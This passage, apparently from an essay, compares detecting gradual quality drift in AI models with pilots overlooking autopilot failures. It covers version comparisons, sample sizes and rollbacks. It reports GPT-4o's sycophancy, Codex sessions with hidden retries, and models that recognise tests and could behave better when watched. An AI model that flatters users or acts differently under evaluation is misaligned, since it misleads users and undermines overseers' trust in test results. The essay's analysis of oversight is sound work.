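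Users' baselines probably also shift when an AI system changes gradually, because users seldom keep old answers to compare with new ones. The published accounts do not show that this happened. Users complained about Claude early on, and they complained more about the goblins as these became more common. People who got used to a slow change would not have complained, so they would be missing from the accounts.

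Compensation is also common in AI systems. If Codex proposes an edit that does not work, the software prompts it to try again, and the final code may look the same as if the first attempt had worked. Codex's engineers also found sessions in which the model retried tasks with longer and longer time limits. A supervisor who sees only finished work would miss these retries, much as the crew of China Airlines 006 overlooked the turning control wheel. But the logs contain every retry, so a display could show the number per task beside its usual value without anyone having to take manual control.

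### Running old versions on old cases

Overseers of AI have some advantages over pilots, who cannot fly the last ten minutes again with a different autopilot. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model and give last month's version and today's the same questions. This comparison does not rely on memory, and a slow drift over ten releases is as visible as a sudden one if the developer always compares with the first release.

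Repetition can also reveal small drops in performance. Suppose a model's success rate falls from 80% to 77%. With 100 questions per version, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so chance easily hides the fall. With 1,500 questions per version, the fall is twice the standard error. A developer can run that many overnight, and needs fewer if both versions answer the same questions.

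Many changes also come in dated releases, which gives investigators a list of possible causes to check. Anthropic found the 3% loss in Claude Code by removing lines from the model's instructions one at a time and testing the result. It also asked newer and older versions of Claude to review the code changes that had caused trouble. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug that deleted reasoning, while Opus 4.6 did not. Developers can also often undo a change by restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. Pilots have no equivalent way to reverse a 10,000-foot loss of altitude.

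Finally, a popular model has millions of users, and only some of them need to notice a fault. Anthropic said users' reports helped it find the causes in both 2025 and 2026.

These advantages depend on testing the whole system that people use. In the 2025 Claude incident, the model had not changed, so a saved copy on a healthy server would have passed every test. The bug in Claude Code appeared only after an hour of inactivity, which an ordinary test would not include. In the Codex and Claude Code cases, staff had been using versions or settings that differed from the public's. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems and to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code.

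Release dates are also more useful to developers than to users. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Users who do not know about an update cannot use its release date to decide when to start looking for changes.

### Values without a gauge

Pilots can check their altitude on an altimeter, but no instrument shows how readily a model should agree with a user or how cautious its advice should be. OpenAI's Model Spec, a written standard for its models, discourages sycophancy, but someone still has to judge whether an answer meets that standard. Their judgement might shift as the answers change. Gino and Bazerman proposed that this happened to people who approved inflated estimates, though a replication failed to confirm their result.

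Developers can test for a change in behaviour once they know what to measure. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. These tests should detect another sycophantic update, but they will not detect a change in a quality nobody has thought to test.

Recent models also often identify a conversation as a possible test. A model that behaves better when it does this could pass all the old cases and still behave worse with real users. This hardly matters for a fault such as sending requests to the wrong server, which spoils answers either way, but it matters more for honesty and obedience. If a new version identifies tests more often than the old one, its scores could improve while its behaviour in ordinary use gets worse. Developers could rerun requests from real conversations, which look less like tests, but they would face the same privacy limits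 as Anthropic's engineers.

People might notice some problems that measurements miss. The expert testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off were right, though they had no measurements to support their impression. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases on such grounds even when A/B tests look good. It has not published how often testers felt the same about updates that turned out to be fine, so one correct warning does not show how reliable such impressions are.
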